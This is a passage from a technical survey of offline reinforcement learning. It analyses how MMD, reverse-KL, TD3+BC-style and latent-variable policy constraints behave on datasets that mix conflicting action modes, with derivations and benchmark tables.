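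BEAR's kernels are wide in this sense. The appendix recommends a setting of 20 for the Gaussian kernel but calls it σ in one place and a variance in another, so σ is either 20 or about 4.5. At these widths, an MMD threshold of 0.05 requires the policy's mean to lie within 0.05σ of the data's mean, which is 1 if σ is 20 and about 0.22 if σ is 4.5. These distances apply to actions before squashing, which maps any value beyond about 3 to nearly the action limit.

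For the two-interval data, both limits allow a policy centred on 0, which hits the obstacle, but exclude policies centred on 1.5 or −1.5, which avoid it. With σ = 20, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 has an MMD of about 0.005, although 95% of its samples are OOD. Moving its mean to 1.5 raises the MMD to 0.075.

Sampling changes the distance, but it does not make the kernel see the gap. For a wide kernel, the sampled MMD² is the squared difference between the two sample means, divided by σ². Its expected value is

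[(m_π − m_β)² + v_π/n + v_β/m]/σ².

The extra term v_π/n is smaller for a policy whose actions are less spread out, which may explain the simulation with the uniform distribution. With four samples on each side and data from a Gaussian of variance 1, an exact copy of the data has an expected value of 0.50/σ². A uniform distribution within one standard deviation of the mean has 0.33/σ², and a policy that always takes the mean action has 0.25/σ². The value falls with the spread, whether or not the actions are within the data's support. This helps when the data have one peak, since the policy can concentrate on fewer actions. But on the two-interval data, the policy that always takes action 0 has the lowest value.

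Kumar and colleagues preferred a Laplacian kernel with σ of 10 or 20. When σ is large, the usual Laplacian kernel, exp(−|x−y|/σ), roughly matches medians instead of means. Every point in the gap is a median of the two-interval data, so matching medians does little to keep the policy out of the gap. For a policy with standard deviation 0.5, the MMD is lowest when the policy's mean is within 0.1 of zero at σ = 20, and near ±0.5 at σ = 10. But if one side has clearly more data, the median lies inside the larger peak, and the Laplacian kernel is safer than the Gaussian.

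### What a narrow kernel does instead

As σ shrinks, the Gaussian-kernel distance approaches

MMD² ≈ σ√(2π) ∫ (π(a) − π_β(a))² da.

A narrow kernel compares the two densities action by action, so the MMD can penalize actions in the gap between the peaks. However, it also turns the constraint back into a distribution constraint. Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy always takes action 0, the most common action. A support constraint should allow this policy. The MMD² is about 0.00007 with a wide kernel (σ = 10), which allows it, but 0.75 with a narrow kernel (σ = 0.2), which does not.

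Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, reached the same conclusion by simulation. They measured the distance between such data and Gaussian policies of different widths. They wanted the distance to be low for every policy no wider than the data, but only a Gaussian kernel with a large σ roughly achieved this. The bandwidth that makes the MMD behave most like a support constraint on one peak therefore also makes it insensitive to the gap between two peaks.

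Narrow kernels also give weak gradients. For two actions at distance d, the kernel's gradient has magnitude (d/σ²) exp(−d²/(2σ²)). At d = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so a policy concentrated in the middle of the gap gets almost no signal about which way to move. Extra action dimensions make the problem worse. At σ = 0.5, two actions that differ by 0.5 in a single dimension have a similarity of 0.61, but if they differ by 0.5 in each of Walker2d's six dimensions, their similarity is only 0.05. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) analyses the dependence on dimension and shows that bandwidths can be too large as well as too small.

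In experiments on other kinds of data, MMD also detected differences reliably only within a limited range of bandwidths. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared sets of 780 music and audio samples, each represented as a vector, whereas BEAR has about four samples per state. They set the squared bandwidth as a multiple of the median squared distance between samples. At 0.05 to 0.1 times the median, the test detected small shifts of the mean in every run and changes that preserved the mean in at least 18 of 20. At 0.01 times the median, it missed the shift in at least 16 of 20 runs. With the usual median bandwidth, it detected the shift in every run but the mean-preserving changes in at most four of 20.

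Even an ideal narrow kernel would not centre a Gaussian on one peak if the Gaussian's width is free to change. In the narrow limit, the integral above is 0.375 for the best Gaussian centred on 1.5, which has a standard deviation of 0.6. The integral is lower, and therefore better, at 0.341 for a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, yet 70% of that Gaussian's samples are OOD.

### Simulations with two peaks

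Zhou and colleagues also used the two-interval data. They simulated the MMD between the data and a policy N(x, 0.5) for different values of the mean x. A useful constraint would have its minima at x = ±1.5, the centres of the two intervals. They report that none of the MMD curves had minima there, and that for large bandwidths the minimum was at x = 0.

The result for large bandwidths follows from the derivation because the data's mean is 0. For other bandwidths, the policy mean that minimizes the MMD can be calculated without sampling noise. With the policy's width fixed, the Gaussian-kernel MMD is lowest when the policy mean is at the highest point of the data density after smoothing by a Gaussian of variance σ² + 0.25, if 0.5 is the policy's standard deviation.

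| Bandwidth σ | Policy mean at the lowest MMD | Policy samples outside the support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1.50 | 32% |
| 1.0 | ±1.37 | 33% |
| 1.2 | ±1.09 | 46% |
| 1.3 | ±0.79 | 67% |
| 1.4 or more | 0 | 95% |

The minimum moves into the gap at a bandwidth σ of about 1.24 and reaches 0 at about 1.38. At σ = 0.5, it is only about 0.001 away from 1.5, so the claim that no curve had its minima at ±1.5 cannot hold for every Gaussian bandwidth. Either the simulation did not include narrow enough kernels, or sampling noise moved the minima. The constraint fails at large σ either way, and BEAR's recommended bandwidths are well inside that range.

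*BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) simulates data with 30% of the probability in a peak at −2 and 70% in a peak at 2, with widths of 0.3 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues moved a narrow Gaussian policy across these data and measured its MMD with what they call a Laplacian kernel. They report that the MMD is lowest when the policy's mean is "around zero", where the data have low density.

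This location is hard to reproduce from the stated settings. The mean of the data is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.8, so a wide Gaussian kernel would put the minimum near 0.8, still in the gap between the peaks. A wide Laplacian kernel in its usual form would put it near the median, about 1.7, which is inside the larger peak. The kernel may have used the squared distance, as the Laplacian formula in BEAR's appendix does, which would put the minimum near 0.8. That could look like "around zero" on a plot that runs from −10 to 10. The simulation supports the case against wide Gaussian kernels, but it is weak evidence against Laplacian ones.

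### Whether BEAR met its constraint, and whether the distance matters

These simulations locate the minimum of the MMD, whereas BEAR only requires the MMD to stay below a threshold. This difference matters less if the MMD never falls below the threshold during training. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) reimplemented BEAR and found that α kept rising at the recommended setting. They inferred that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint and that BEAR in effect applied a large fixed penalty. A large penalty pushes the policy towards the minimum of the MMD, wherever that lies.

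Sampling error may be part of the reason. With four actions sampled from the policy and four from the data, even a policy that matches the data exactly has an expected sampled MMD² of (1 − s)/2, where s is the average kernel similarity between two data actions at the same state. For a Laplacian kernel with σ = 20, this stays below 0.05² only if two such actions differ by less than about 0.1 on average. This estimate assumes that the threshold applies to the MMD itself, as the paper writes it, not its square.

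Wu and colleagues then replaced the adaptive α with a fixed one, which did slightly better. They also compared the MMD with two ways of estimating the KL divergence and with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. When they tuned each separately, none was consistently better, which contradicts the earlier ablation in favour of the MMD. They attribute the discrepancy to researchers reusing settings tuned for the MMD, which makes the KL look worse. They also briefly tried distances designed to match support and saw no clear benefit.

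However, Wu and colleagues did not test two-peaked data. They used five datasets for each of four simulated robots. One came from a partly trained policy, and each of the others combined 40% from that policy, 40% from a noisy version of it and 20% from uniformly random actions. These mixtures have several sources but only one main peak at each state, with noise around it. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise in such tasks produces more variety in the states than in the actions at any one state, and they expect support matching to matter more in smaller state spaces. Their result shows that the choice of distance matters little on one-peaked data with good tuning.

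### Evidence from benchmark scores

D4RL's medium-expert datasets are closer to this case because they combine data from two policies of different skill. Zhou and colleagues list normalised scores for BEAR and PLAS, with most of the BEAR scores taken from the D4RL paper.

| Dataset | BEAR | PLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium | 59.1 | 44.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 40.1 | 89.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 41.7 | 39.3 |
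| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 53.4 | 96.6 |
| Hopper medium | 52.1 | 32.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 82.0 | 111.0 |

The Hopper medium-expert row uses a corrected dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that the original D4RL file combined expert data with the medium policy's training history instead of its final behaviour. BEAR scored 96.3 on the original file.

BEAR leads on all three medium datasets but trails on all three medium-expert ones. On Walker2d, adding expert data lowers its score from 59.1 to 40.1. We would expect this if pooling made the MMD constraint fail, but BEAR improves with expert data on the other two robots, so pooling does not always hurt it.

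BEAR and PLAS differ in much more than their constraint, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of the MMD. BEAR uses a Gaussian policy and a Gaussian model of the data, while PLAS uses a deterministic policy and a more flexible model. Their critics differ too, and Zhou and colleagues adjusted the permitted range of PLAS's policy for HalfCheetah medium-expert. Returns also do not show which actions a policy took. On Walker2d medium-expert, BEAR's Q-values were far above the returns it earned. Backups through OOD actions would produce such overestimates, but so could other critic errors.

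Zhang and colleagues compared two constraints within one algorithm, training it on six D4RL datasets with either the MMD or an upper bound on the reverse KL. The two versions did about equally well on Hopper data from a random policy and from a training history. The KL version did slightly better on the medium datasets for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and much better on the medium-expert datasets, where the MMD version learned nothing better than plain imitation. Their model of the data can represent several peaks, so the MMD version's poor results there do not come from fitting a single Gaussian beforehand.

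This is the best benchmark evidence against the MMD on pooled data, though it rests on three training runs per setting. The paper lists one set of tuning rules, with none specific to the MMD, so the problem Wu and colleagues found with reused settings could account for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also did not count OOD actions or check whether the two policies conflict at the same states.

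More recent results on BEAR leave the same uncertainty. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, trained BEAR on pools of random, medium and expert data, again with a threshold of 0.05. Keeping only episodes with above-average discounted reward raised its return from 657 to 7,845 on HalfCheetah and from 1,755 to 3,355 on Walker2d. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the return fell from 3,855 to 2,898, and on Hopper it was poor with or without filtering. Removing weak episodes may remove conflicting actions, but it also gives the policy better behaviour to stay close to. TD3+BC and IQL, which do not use the MMD, also improved on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

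Recent work treats this as a problem with statistical distances in general. *LASER* (2026) states that constraints based on these distances may fail to prevent OOD actions or may limit how far the policy can improve on the data, depending on the distance. *ReFORM* (2026) notes that the MMD has helped on some tasks but replaces the distance with a policy built to generate only actions within the support.

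## Reverse KL and other ways to commit to one mode

When two groups of drivers pass an obstacle on different sides, a Gaussian policy can avoid the obstacle only by copying just one group. Forward-KL fitting and a wide-kernel MMD both penalise this, because they compare the policy with all the data at once. Reverse KL permits it, with a penalty that depends on how common the chosen mode is. Other methods commit to a mode by following the critic's gradient, or by fitting several modes and imitating the most valuable one.

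### The price of a mode

Suppose the recorded actions at a state form two narrow Gaussian peaks, with a share w of them in the right-hand peak, and the policy matches that peak exactly. Where the policy is likely to act, the left-hand peak adds almost nothing to the data density π_β, so π_β is w times the policy's density π. The reverse KL is the average of ln(π/π_β) over the policy's actions, so it equals −ln w. This is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at w = 0.5 and 4.6 nats at w = 0.01.

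With equal peaks at −1.5 and 1.5, each with standard deviation 0.3, the two directions of the KL rank the candidates in opposite order:

| Gaussian policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.53 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.3 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

Narrowing the centred policy to its best width lowers its reverse KL only to 3.3. The result depends on the distance between the peaks, which is ten standard deviations here. If the peaks are less than about 5.6 standard deviations apart and the policy's width is free to vary, a broad Gaussian over both has a lower reverse KL than one fitted to a single peak, so minimising reverse KL averages the peaks again.

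For the earlier data on [−2, −1] and [1, 2], the reverse KL of every Gaussian is infinite, because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere and the data have none in the gap. Implementations avoid this by replacing π_β with a smooth model. The penalty in the gap then depends on the model's tails, where there are no data to check the model against.

Reverse KL also has a simple relation to the advantage-weighted target π*. Substituting the formula for π* gives

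D_KL(π || π*) = D_KL(π || π_β) − E_π[A]/λ + ln Z.

Minimising the left-hand side is therefore the same as maximising E_π[A] − λ D_KL(π || π_β). *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* builds its algorithm, SRPO, on this equivalence. If a policy commits to one mode, moving from the common mode to one of weight w adds λ ln((1−w)/w) to the penalty. A mode with 9% of the data is therefore worth choosing only if its advantage is at least 2.3λ higher, and a mode with 1% needs 4.6λ. With 9% of the data in the rarer mode, the forward-KL Gaussian needed an advantage difference of 3.9λ just to bring its mean into the support.

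A policy that commits to one mode can still choose a bad one. In LAPO's navigation task, the AWAC mixture still favoured the worse side. If the edges of the intervals were slightly smoothed, a reverse-KL Gaussian fitted to the same target would always go to that side and earn 1, compared with 2.43 for the averaging Gaussian.

If the policy has a fixed, very narrow width, reverse KL favours the tallest peak in the action distribution over the one containing the most data. A peak with 30% of the data and a standard deviation of 0.2 is taller than one with 70% and a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy can therefore imitate a consistent source, such as a scripted controller, even when most of the data comes from people whose actions vary more.

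These comparisons concern the best policy overall, but training follows gradients from wherever the policy starts. To reach the right-hand peak of the example, a nearly deterministic policy on the left-hand peak has to cross a region where the log-density falls by up to about 15 per unit of action. If Q rises steadily from left to right, it can be 44λ higher at the right-hand peak and the policy will still stay on the left. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such local optima caused BRAC+'s weaker results on data from random policies, and *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that a reverse-KL objective collapsed early on data pooled from several tasks.

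### When the density model is wrong

Computing reverse KL requires the log-density of the data at actions the policy proposes, including actions absent from the data. A poor model of this density can stop reverse KL from committing the policy to one mode, and this error is present before the policy update begins. If the model is a single Gaussian fitted to the two intervals, a narrow policy at 0, in the gap between them, has a reverse KL 0.48 lower than the same policy at 1.5, inside one of the intervals. The penalty therefore pushes the policy into the gap.

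SRPO uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from recorded actions and can represent several peaks. Such a model directly estimates the gradient of the log-density, which is all that a deterministic policy needs:

gradient = ∇_a Q(s,a) + λ ∇_a ln π_β(a|s), evaluated at the policy's action.

In two-dimensional illustrations with hand-made Q-functions, raising the weight of the second term moved the policy's actions away from the highest Q-values and onto the data. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the same approach with a Gaussian policy for tasks that also limit a safety cost. They describe reverse KL as harder to optimise than forward KL, and their analysis assumes that the diffusion model learns the behaviour policy perfectly.

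*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) questions the need for a separate policy. Its method draws candidate actions from the behaviour model and selects among them, whereas earlier methods mostly used behaviour models to build a constraint. It does not need a policy with a computable density, but it depends on an accurate behaviour model just as much as earlier methods do.

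BRAC+ keeps the Gaussian policy and replaces the noisy sampled estimate of the KL with a bound. Zhang and colleagues fit a conditional variational autoencoder, which explains each action through a hidden variable z. An encoder q(z|s,a) infers z from an action, and a decoder p(a|s,z) produces actions from z. The standard lower bound on the log-density of such a model is

ln π_β(a|s) ≥ E_{z∼q}[ln p(a|s,z)] − D_KL(q(z|s,a) || p(z)).

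Inserting this into the reverse KL gives their penalty:

D_KL(π || π_β) ≤ E_{a∼π, z∼q}[ D_KL(π(·|s) || p(·|s,z)) + D_KL(q(z|s,a) || p(z)) ].

Every distribution inside the brackets is Gaussian, so both terms have closed forms. If z were just a label for the left or right peak, a policy on a peak of weight w would have a first term of zero and a second term of −ln w, which equals the penalty calculated above.

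Two steps in the argument are loose. The first term treats z as independent of the action that produced it. If the encoder is accurate, this can only raise the bound, and it does so most for policies spread over several peaks. Zhang and colleagues also treat the gap between the bound and the true KL as constant for a given dataset, so that the choice of threshold can account for it. But the gap depends on the policy's actions, and it may be largest for OOD actions, which the encoder was not trained on.

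The threshold varied widely. It was 0.2 nats above the smallest achievable value on medium-expert data and 7.0 nats above it on HalfCheetah medium. If the bound is exact, a policy that uses the 0.2 nats evenly across states can choose the rarer of two narrow modes only in states where that mode accounts for at least 45% of the data.

### Q-values can diverge at a small KL

A KL limit restricts the policy's probabilities but not the size of the Q-values they multiply. Suppose the data contain an action b 1% of the time and the policy takes it 5% of the time. The reverse KL is only 0.04. If the critic overestimates b by 1,000, the policy's expected Q-value is 40 higher than the data's, and the next backup propagates this error.

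Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how this can continue. It has two assumptions. The current policy is never a local maximum of the expected Q-value, so each update can improve on it. After each round of backups, the average Q-value of the data's actions also rises by more than

(largest change in Q at any action) × √(KL/2).

Under these assumptions, the policy's expected Q-value increases in every round. The policy update raises it under the old Q-function. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how far two averages can differ when the KL is small, then carries the rise on the data's actions over to the policy's actions. (The constant is right if Q changes in the same direction for every action, and otherwise the condition is stricter.)

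The theorem proves a steady increase, which is weaker than divergence because an increasing sequence can level off. Its second assumption is also demanding. When the KL is 0.69, the average rise must exceed 59% of the largest change anywhere, and when the KL is 2 or more, no Q-function can satisfy the assumption. Zhang and colleagues say the assumption typically holds at rarely visited states, where the critic's gradients are large.

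Their remedy adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

η E_{a∼π}[ ‖∇_a Q(s,a)‖ × f(D_KL(π || π_β)) ],

where f is a positive, increasing function and training adjusts the weight η. The further the policy strays from the data, the flatter the penalty makes Q, until a further step brings no gain. Zhang and colleagues say this guarantees convergence, although a penalty only encourages flat gradients and does not enforce them. Without it, the Q-values diverged on three of the six datasets they examined: Walker2d medium, Hopper random and a Hopper training history. On that last dataset, the penalty made the MMD version of the algorithm worse.

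On six pooled datasets (medium-expert data and training histories), BRAC+ averaged 76.3, compared with 28 to 29 for two versions of the original BRAC, which estimated the divergence from samples. BRAC+ also changed the critic, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the bound. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the Q-values of unseen actions, averaged 65.6 on the same datasets. On single-policy datasets, CQL scored higher than BRAC+, 39.1 to 34.9.

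Zhang and colleagues describe another problem, which better KL estimates would not solve. If a large, poor dataset includes a few expert runs, the policy may commit to the expert's actions and then drift into states the expert never visited. It might have done better by recombining the weaker data.

### TD3+BC and the gradient in the gap

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided density models altogether. Their TD3+BC takes TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy μ(s), and maximises

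c Q(s,μ(s)) − (μ(s) − a)²

over the recorded pairs (s,a). The weight c is 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value, so that the size of the rewards does not change the balance between the two terms.

Averaged over the actions at one state, the squared error is (μ − m)² plus a constant, where m is the mean recorded action. The penalty therefore contains no information about peaks. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

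μ = m + (c/2) Q'(μ),

where Q' is the slope of Q with respect to the action. When m lies between two peaks, the slope there decides whether the policy leaves the gap, and the critic has no data there.

The two intervals become [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1] when rescaled to TD3+BC's action range of −1 to 1. If each contains half the data, Q can hold the policy at 0.5, the edge of the support, only if its slope there with respect to the action is 0.4 times its average absolute value. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, Q is around 100, so the slope must be about 40.

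If the right side is worth 10 and the left side 1, a critic that joins them with a straight line has a slope of 9 in the gap. A slope of 2.2 would be enough to move the policy right, so it moves and stops at 0.5. The critic overestimates the value in the gap, which is actually 0, but its slope points in a useful direction. If both sides are worth 10, the line is flat and the policy stays at 0, where it hits the obstacle. A false peak in the gap would also hold it there. A critic that had learned the gap's low value could push the policy out to either side, but it cannot learn this from the data.

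With 9% of the data on the right, as in the navigation task, the mean moves to −0.615, inside the left interval. If the critic is flat across that interval, the policy stays there and earns 1, even though the objective is much higher on the right. The squared error causes no OOD action here, but the policy is stuck on the worse mode.

TD3+BC also uses μ(s') in its Bellman backups, so an averaged action can damage the critic as well as the finished policy.

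Fujimoto and Gu write that there is no fundamental argument for preferring one divergence over another. Their results on D4RL's locomotion data agreed. TD3+BC scored a total of 979 over 15 datasets, against 975 for the best competitor and 595 for plain imitation. Adding expert data to medium data raised its score from 42.8 to 97.9 on HalfCheetah and from 79.7 to 101.1 on Walker2d. Pooling two skill levels therefore did not cause the damage expected from averaging, perhaps because the states or the Q-values separate the two sources. Their argument fails at a state with two separated and equally good peaks, as the worked example shows.

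*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov et al., 2023) tested a refined version of TD3+BC on 51 datasets, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches TD3+BC as a strong baseline.

### Following the gradient or weighting the data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, directly compared using the critic's gradient with advantage weighting. They first trained a Q-function without involving any policy, then extracted policies from it in different ways, including AWR and DDPG+BC. Much like TD3+BC, DDPG+BC maximises the sum of Q at the policy's mean action and the log-likelihood of the recorded actions. Across 15,488 runs, DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings (eight environments, each with two ways of learning values). The largest gaps were on data from exploratory policies.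 On one walking task, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR 99.

Park and colleagues attribute part of the difference between AWR and DDPG+BC to covering modes versus seeking them. AWR only imitates, so its actions stay within the convex hull of the recorded actions, the region between them. DDPG+BC can move actions toward higher Q-values, even slightly outside the hull. On the walking data, AWR's actions clustered around the origin, while those of DDPG+BC spread out. When sources conflict, staying in the hull does not prevent out-of-distribution actions, because the hull includes the gap between two peaks in the data.

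Their other explanations concern AWR's weights rather than peaks. A transition with weight e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 transitions with weight e², so AWR can overfit a handful of examples. All the weights are positive, so a flexible network with little data can raise the likelihood of every recorded action, good or bad.

Park and colleagues advise practitioners to "always use behavior-constrained policy gradient". Their evidence is less direct for conflicting sources. None of their datasets isolates states with two separated peaks, and they tuned the strength of each method separately for every combination of data sizes, which favours methods that need careful tuning. They also trained the Q-function first, so OOD actions could not enter its backups, whereas in TD3+BC they can. The results still suggest that taking actions slightly outside the support can raise returns when the critic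 generalises well.

### A reverse-KL version of TD3+BC

*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* introduces TD3+RKL, which aims to keep TD3+BC's simplicity while removing its pull towards the mean. The derivation starts from the reverse KL of a Gaussian policy with mean μ and fixed width σ, because reverse KL would otherwise reward the policy for spreading out. The resulting objective sums exp(−(μ − a)²/2σ²) over the recorded actions a. When σ is small, this sum has a maximum near each peak in the data, so the objective is mode-seeking.

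The paper then drops the exponential because it is an increasing function, and penalises

(μ − a)² − α(μ − b)²,

where b is the midpoint of two actions drawn at random from the dataset. Dropping an increasing function from a whole objective leaves its maximum in place, but dropping it from each term of a sum does not. The experiments use α = 1, at which the μ² terms cancel and leave −2μ(a − b) plus a constant. On average this pushes the policy at a constant rate away from the dataset's overall mean action, towards the side where the local mean lies. If the two means are equal, the penalty has no effect and only Q moves the policy. As printed, the regulariser removes the pull towards the gap but adds no pull towards either peak.

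TD3+RKL also weights the penalty by state, to weaken the penalty where recorded actions vary widely. But with the constants printed in the paper, the weight stays above 0.99 for any actions between −1 and 1, so the code may use different values.

The experiments pool D4RL's random data with better data, giving nine mixed datasets. TD3+RKL averaged 62.0 over five seeds and TD3+BC 49.4. BRAC, which penalises reverse KL directly, averaged only 12.9. The pools of random and expert data show how uneven the gains were:

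| Robot | TD3+BC, random and expert | TD3+RKL, random and expert | TD3+RKL, expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 89.8 | 107.5 | 106.4 |
| Hopper | 99.7 | 111.8 | 112.3 |
| Walker2d | 3.5 | 20.7 | 106.9 |

On Walker2d, adding random data lowered TD3+RKL's score by 86 points. The paper acknowledges this drop and suggests that the regulariser should also account for how good each source is.

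These scores are weak evidence for mode-seeking. A random policy spreads its actions widely, so an action midway between two sources may well be in the support. The paper's only isolated comparison of its regulariser with others uses expert data, so the gain on mixed data could come from a weaker pull towards the mean.

### Imitating the most valuable mode

Reverse KL penalizes a policy for choosing a rare mode, even when that mode's actions have high value. *Learning on One Mode* (Wang, Jin and Montana, 2024) avoids this penalty by choosing the mode by value alone. Its algorithm, LOM, first fits a mixture of M Gaussians to the actions at each state. It learns the Q-function of the behaviour policy from recorded next actions, so no OOD action enters the backups. LOM then averages Q over samples from each component and picks the component with the highest average. Finally, it trains a single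 Gaussian on samples from that component, weighted by advantage. This last step uses forward KL, which is harmless here because the target has only one peak.

Picking the best component at every state provably gives a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy if the mixture and the Q-values are exact. In practice, this selection treats a component with 1% of the data the same as one with 99%, although the smaller component's value estimate rests on far fewer examples, and picking the highest average value favours overestimates.

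Wang, Jin and Montana built three robot-arm tasks to test the idea on conflicting actions. The expert data lead from the same state to four goals in different directions. One goal gives a reward of 2, and the others give 1.

| Task | Imitation, one Gaussian | Imitation, mixture | AWAC | LOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14.3 | 17.1 | 32.4 | 47.2 |
| Push | 11.8 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 44.3 |
| Pick and place | 3.6 | 8.1 | 22.7 | 34.2 |

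Imitation helps only a little, even though the mixture can represent all four directions. A policy that reached a random goal each time would earn 62.5% of the best return, but the mixture gets 36% of LOM's score on the reaching task, probably because it draws a new component at every step and the arm keeps changing direction. AWAC finds the best direction but still samples out-of-distribution actions around it. Two generative models that weight all the data by advantage came within 6.4 points of LOM on every task, so a flexible policy class recovers most of the gain without committing to one component.

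LOM had the highest average score over four seeds on 12 of 15 D4RL datasets, though most of the baseline scores came from earlier work. Its largest lead, 100.8 to 89.0, was on Hopper medium, which comes from a single policy. On datasets of training histories, which mix many versions of a policy, it led by at most about three points. Avoiding conflicts between sources therefore cannot explain all of LOM's advantage.

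Whether the method works as intended depends on the number of components. With too few, one component can stretch across several peaks, and LOM then imitates OOD actions, as a single Gaussian does. With too many, the chosen component can become so narrow that the policy has almost nothing to learn from. On the training histories, scores generally rose with M up to 10, but beyond that they improved on only some datasets. Wang, Jin and Montana note that the right number differs from state to state and that counting the peaks at every state would take a lot of computation.

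## Latent-variable policies on twelve mixed-source tasks

Latent-variable methods keep all the modes at each state, whereas LOM picks one and ignores the others. They train a generative model that turns a hidden vector z into an action resembling the recorded ones, and the policy chooses z instead of the action. A simple policy over z can reach either side of the obstacle without averaging the two. But it stays within the data distribution only if every z it is allowed to choose produces an action that some source took.

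### How PLAS limits the policy's actions

PLAS, short for "policy in the latent action space", trains in two stages. Zhou and colleagues first fit a conditional variational autoencoder as BRAC+ does, by maximising a lower bound on the log-density of the recorded actions. One term of the bound rewards the decoder for reconstructing those actions accurately, and a KL term pulls the encoder's output towards the prior, a standard normal distribution. The decoder therefore learns to turn latent values z that are common under the prior into recorded actions.

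The second stage freezes the decoder and trains a policy network that outputs one z per state. A squashing function keeps each component of z between −2 and 2, and the decoder turns the result into an action. The algorithm improves the policy by backpropagating the critic's gradient through the decoder to z. Bellman backups also use decoded actions, so the restriction applies during training as well as at test time.

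The actor's objective has no term for distance from the data, so there is no penalty weight to tune, and the policy can always choose an action that the sources took only occasionally. This access to rare actions is the main difference from BCQ (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019). BCQ draws candidate actions from the same kind of model, adjusts them slightly and executes the one with the highest Q-value. With ten candidates, it has about a 10% chance of drawing an action that makes up 1% of the data.

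The limit on z still excludes very rare actions. If z has one dimension and larger values decode to larger actions, a limit of 2 excludes the top 2.3% of the prior, so PLAS cannot reach a mode at the upper end of the action range that holds less than 2.3% of the data. Zhou and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 on the locomotion datasets. A limit of 2 worked well on most of them, but 0.5 was best on Hopper's training history and on HalfCheetah medium-expert. They compared the limits by running the policies in the simulator, which a practitioner with only a fixed dataset could not do.

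PLAS was also tested on a physical robot that slides its gripper along the edge of a cloth. The data combined about 7,000 steps from an earlier training run with about 300 steps, or 4% of the total, from an expert policy. PLAS finished at about the expert's level. Plain imitation and BCQ did poorly, and BEAR did reasonably well at first but soon got worse. On Walker2d medium-expert, where BEAR overestimated its returns, PLAS's Q-values were close to the returns it earned. This closer match is indirect evidence that fewer bad actions entered PLAS's backups than BEAR's.

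### Why a bounded latent is not a guarantee

Zhou and colleagues claim only that a z with high prior probability is likely to decode to an action with high probability in the data. The exceptions include values of z that decode to actions between two modes. A decoder network is continuous in z, so if z = −1 gives the action −1.5 and z = 1 gives 1.5, some z in between gives 0, which hits the obstacle.

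How much of the latent space leads into the gap depends on the decoder's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of z. In the earlier data on [−2, −1] and [1, 2], the gap is 2 wide, so the decoder needs a stretch of at least 2/L in z to cross it. If the decoder gives both sides equal probability, this stretch has a prior probability of at least

2Φ(1/L) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is 38% for L = 2, 8% for L = 10 and 0.8% for L = 100. Extra latent dimensions do not lower the bound.

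Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that when a network transforms Gaussian noise deterministically, its error has a lower bound that depends on L and on the distance between the modes. Because researchers often limit L to stabilise training, a stable model may fit separated modes badly. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to imitation policies and shows that a smooth generator can represent only a limited number of separated modes. A decoder may therefore drop a source's actions altogether, which causes no OOD actions but prevents the policy from reproducing that source's behaviour.

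These probabilities apply to random draws of z, whereas PLAS searches for the z with the highest Q-value. Random draws rarely land in a stretch with a prior probability of 0.8%, but the search can select a z there if the critic overestimates actions in the gap. Limiting z to ±2 does not exclude the stretch, which lies around z = 0 when the data are balanced. A tighter limit makes the stretch a larger share of the allowed range. For L = 10, it covers at least 5% of [−2, 2] and at least 20% of [−0.5, 0.5].

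Limiting each component of z separately confines z to a box, which causes another problem when z has many dimensions. In 12 dimensions, a typical draw from the prior lies about 3.5 from the origin, but the corners of the box are 6.9 away. Only about three draws in a million fall that far out, so the decoder gets almost no training there. *ReFORM* avoids these corners by using a uniform prior on a ball and keeping the latent policy inside that ball.

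The restriction also depends on how well the decoder fits the data. *LASER* explicitly assumes a good fit and warns that a poor decoder may produce actions outside the data's support or be too simple to capture the data. In the worst case, the KL term in the training objective dominates and z carries no information about the action. A decoder trained with squared error then outputs the mean recorded action for every z, which causes the collision in the obstacle example. *SPAARS* (2026) describes a limitation that remains even when the decoder fits well. If z has fewer dimensions than the action, the decoder cannot produce every action, which caps the return of even the best latent policy.

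### How LAPO changes the decoder

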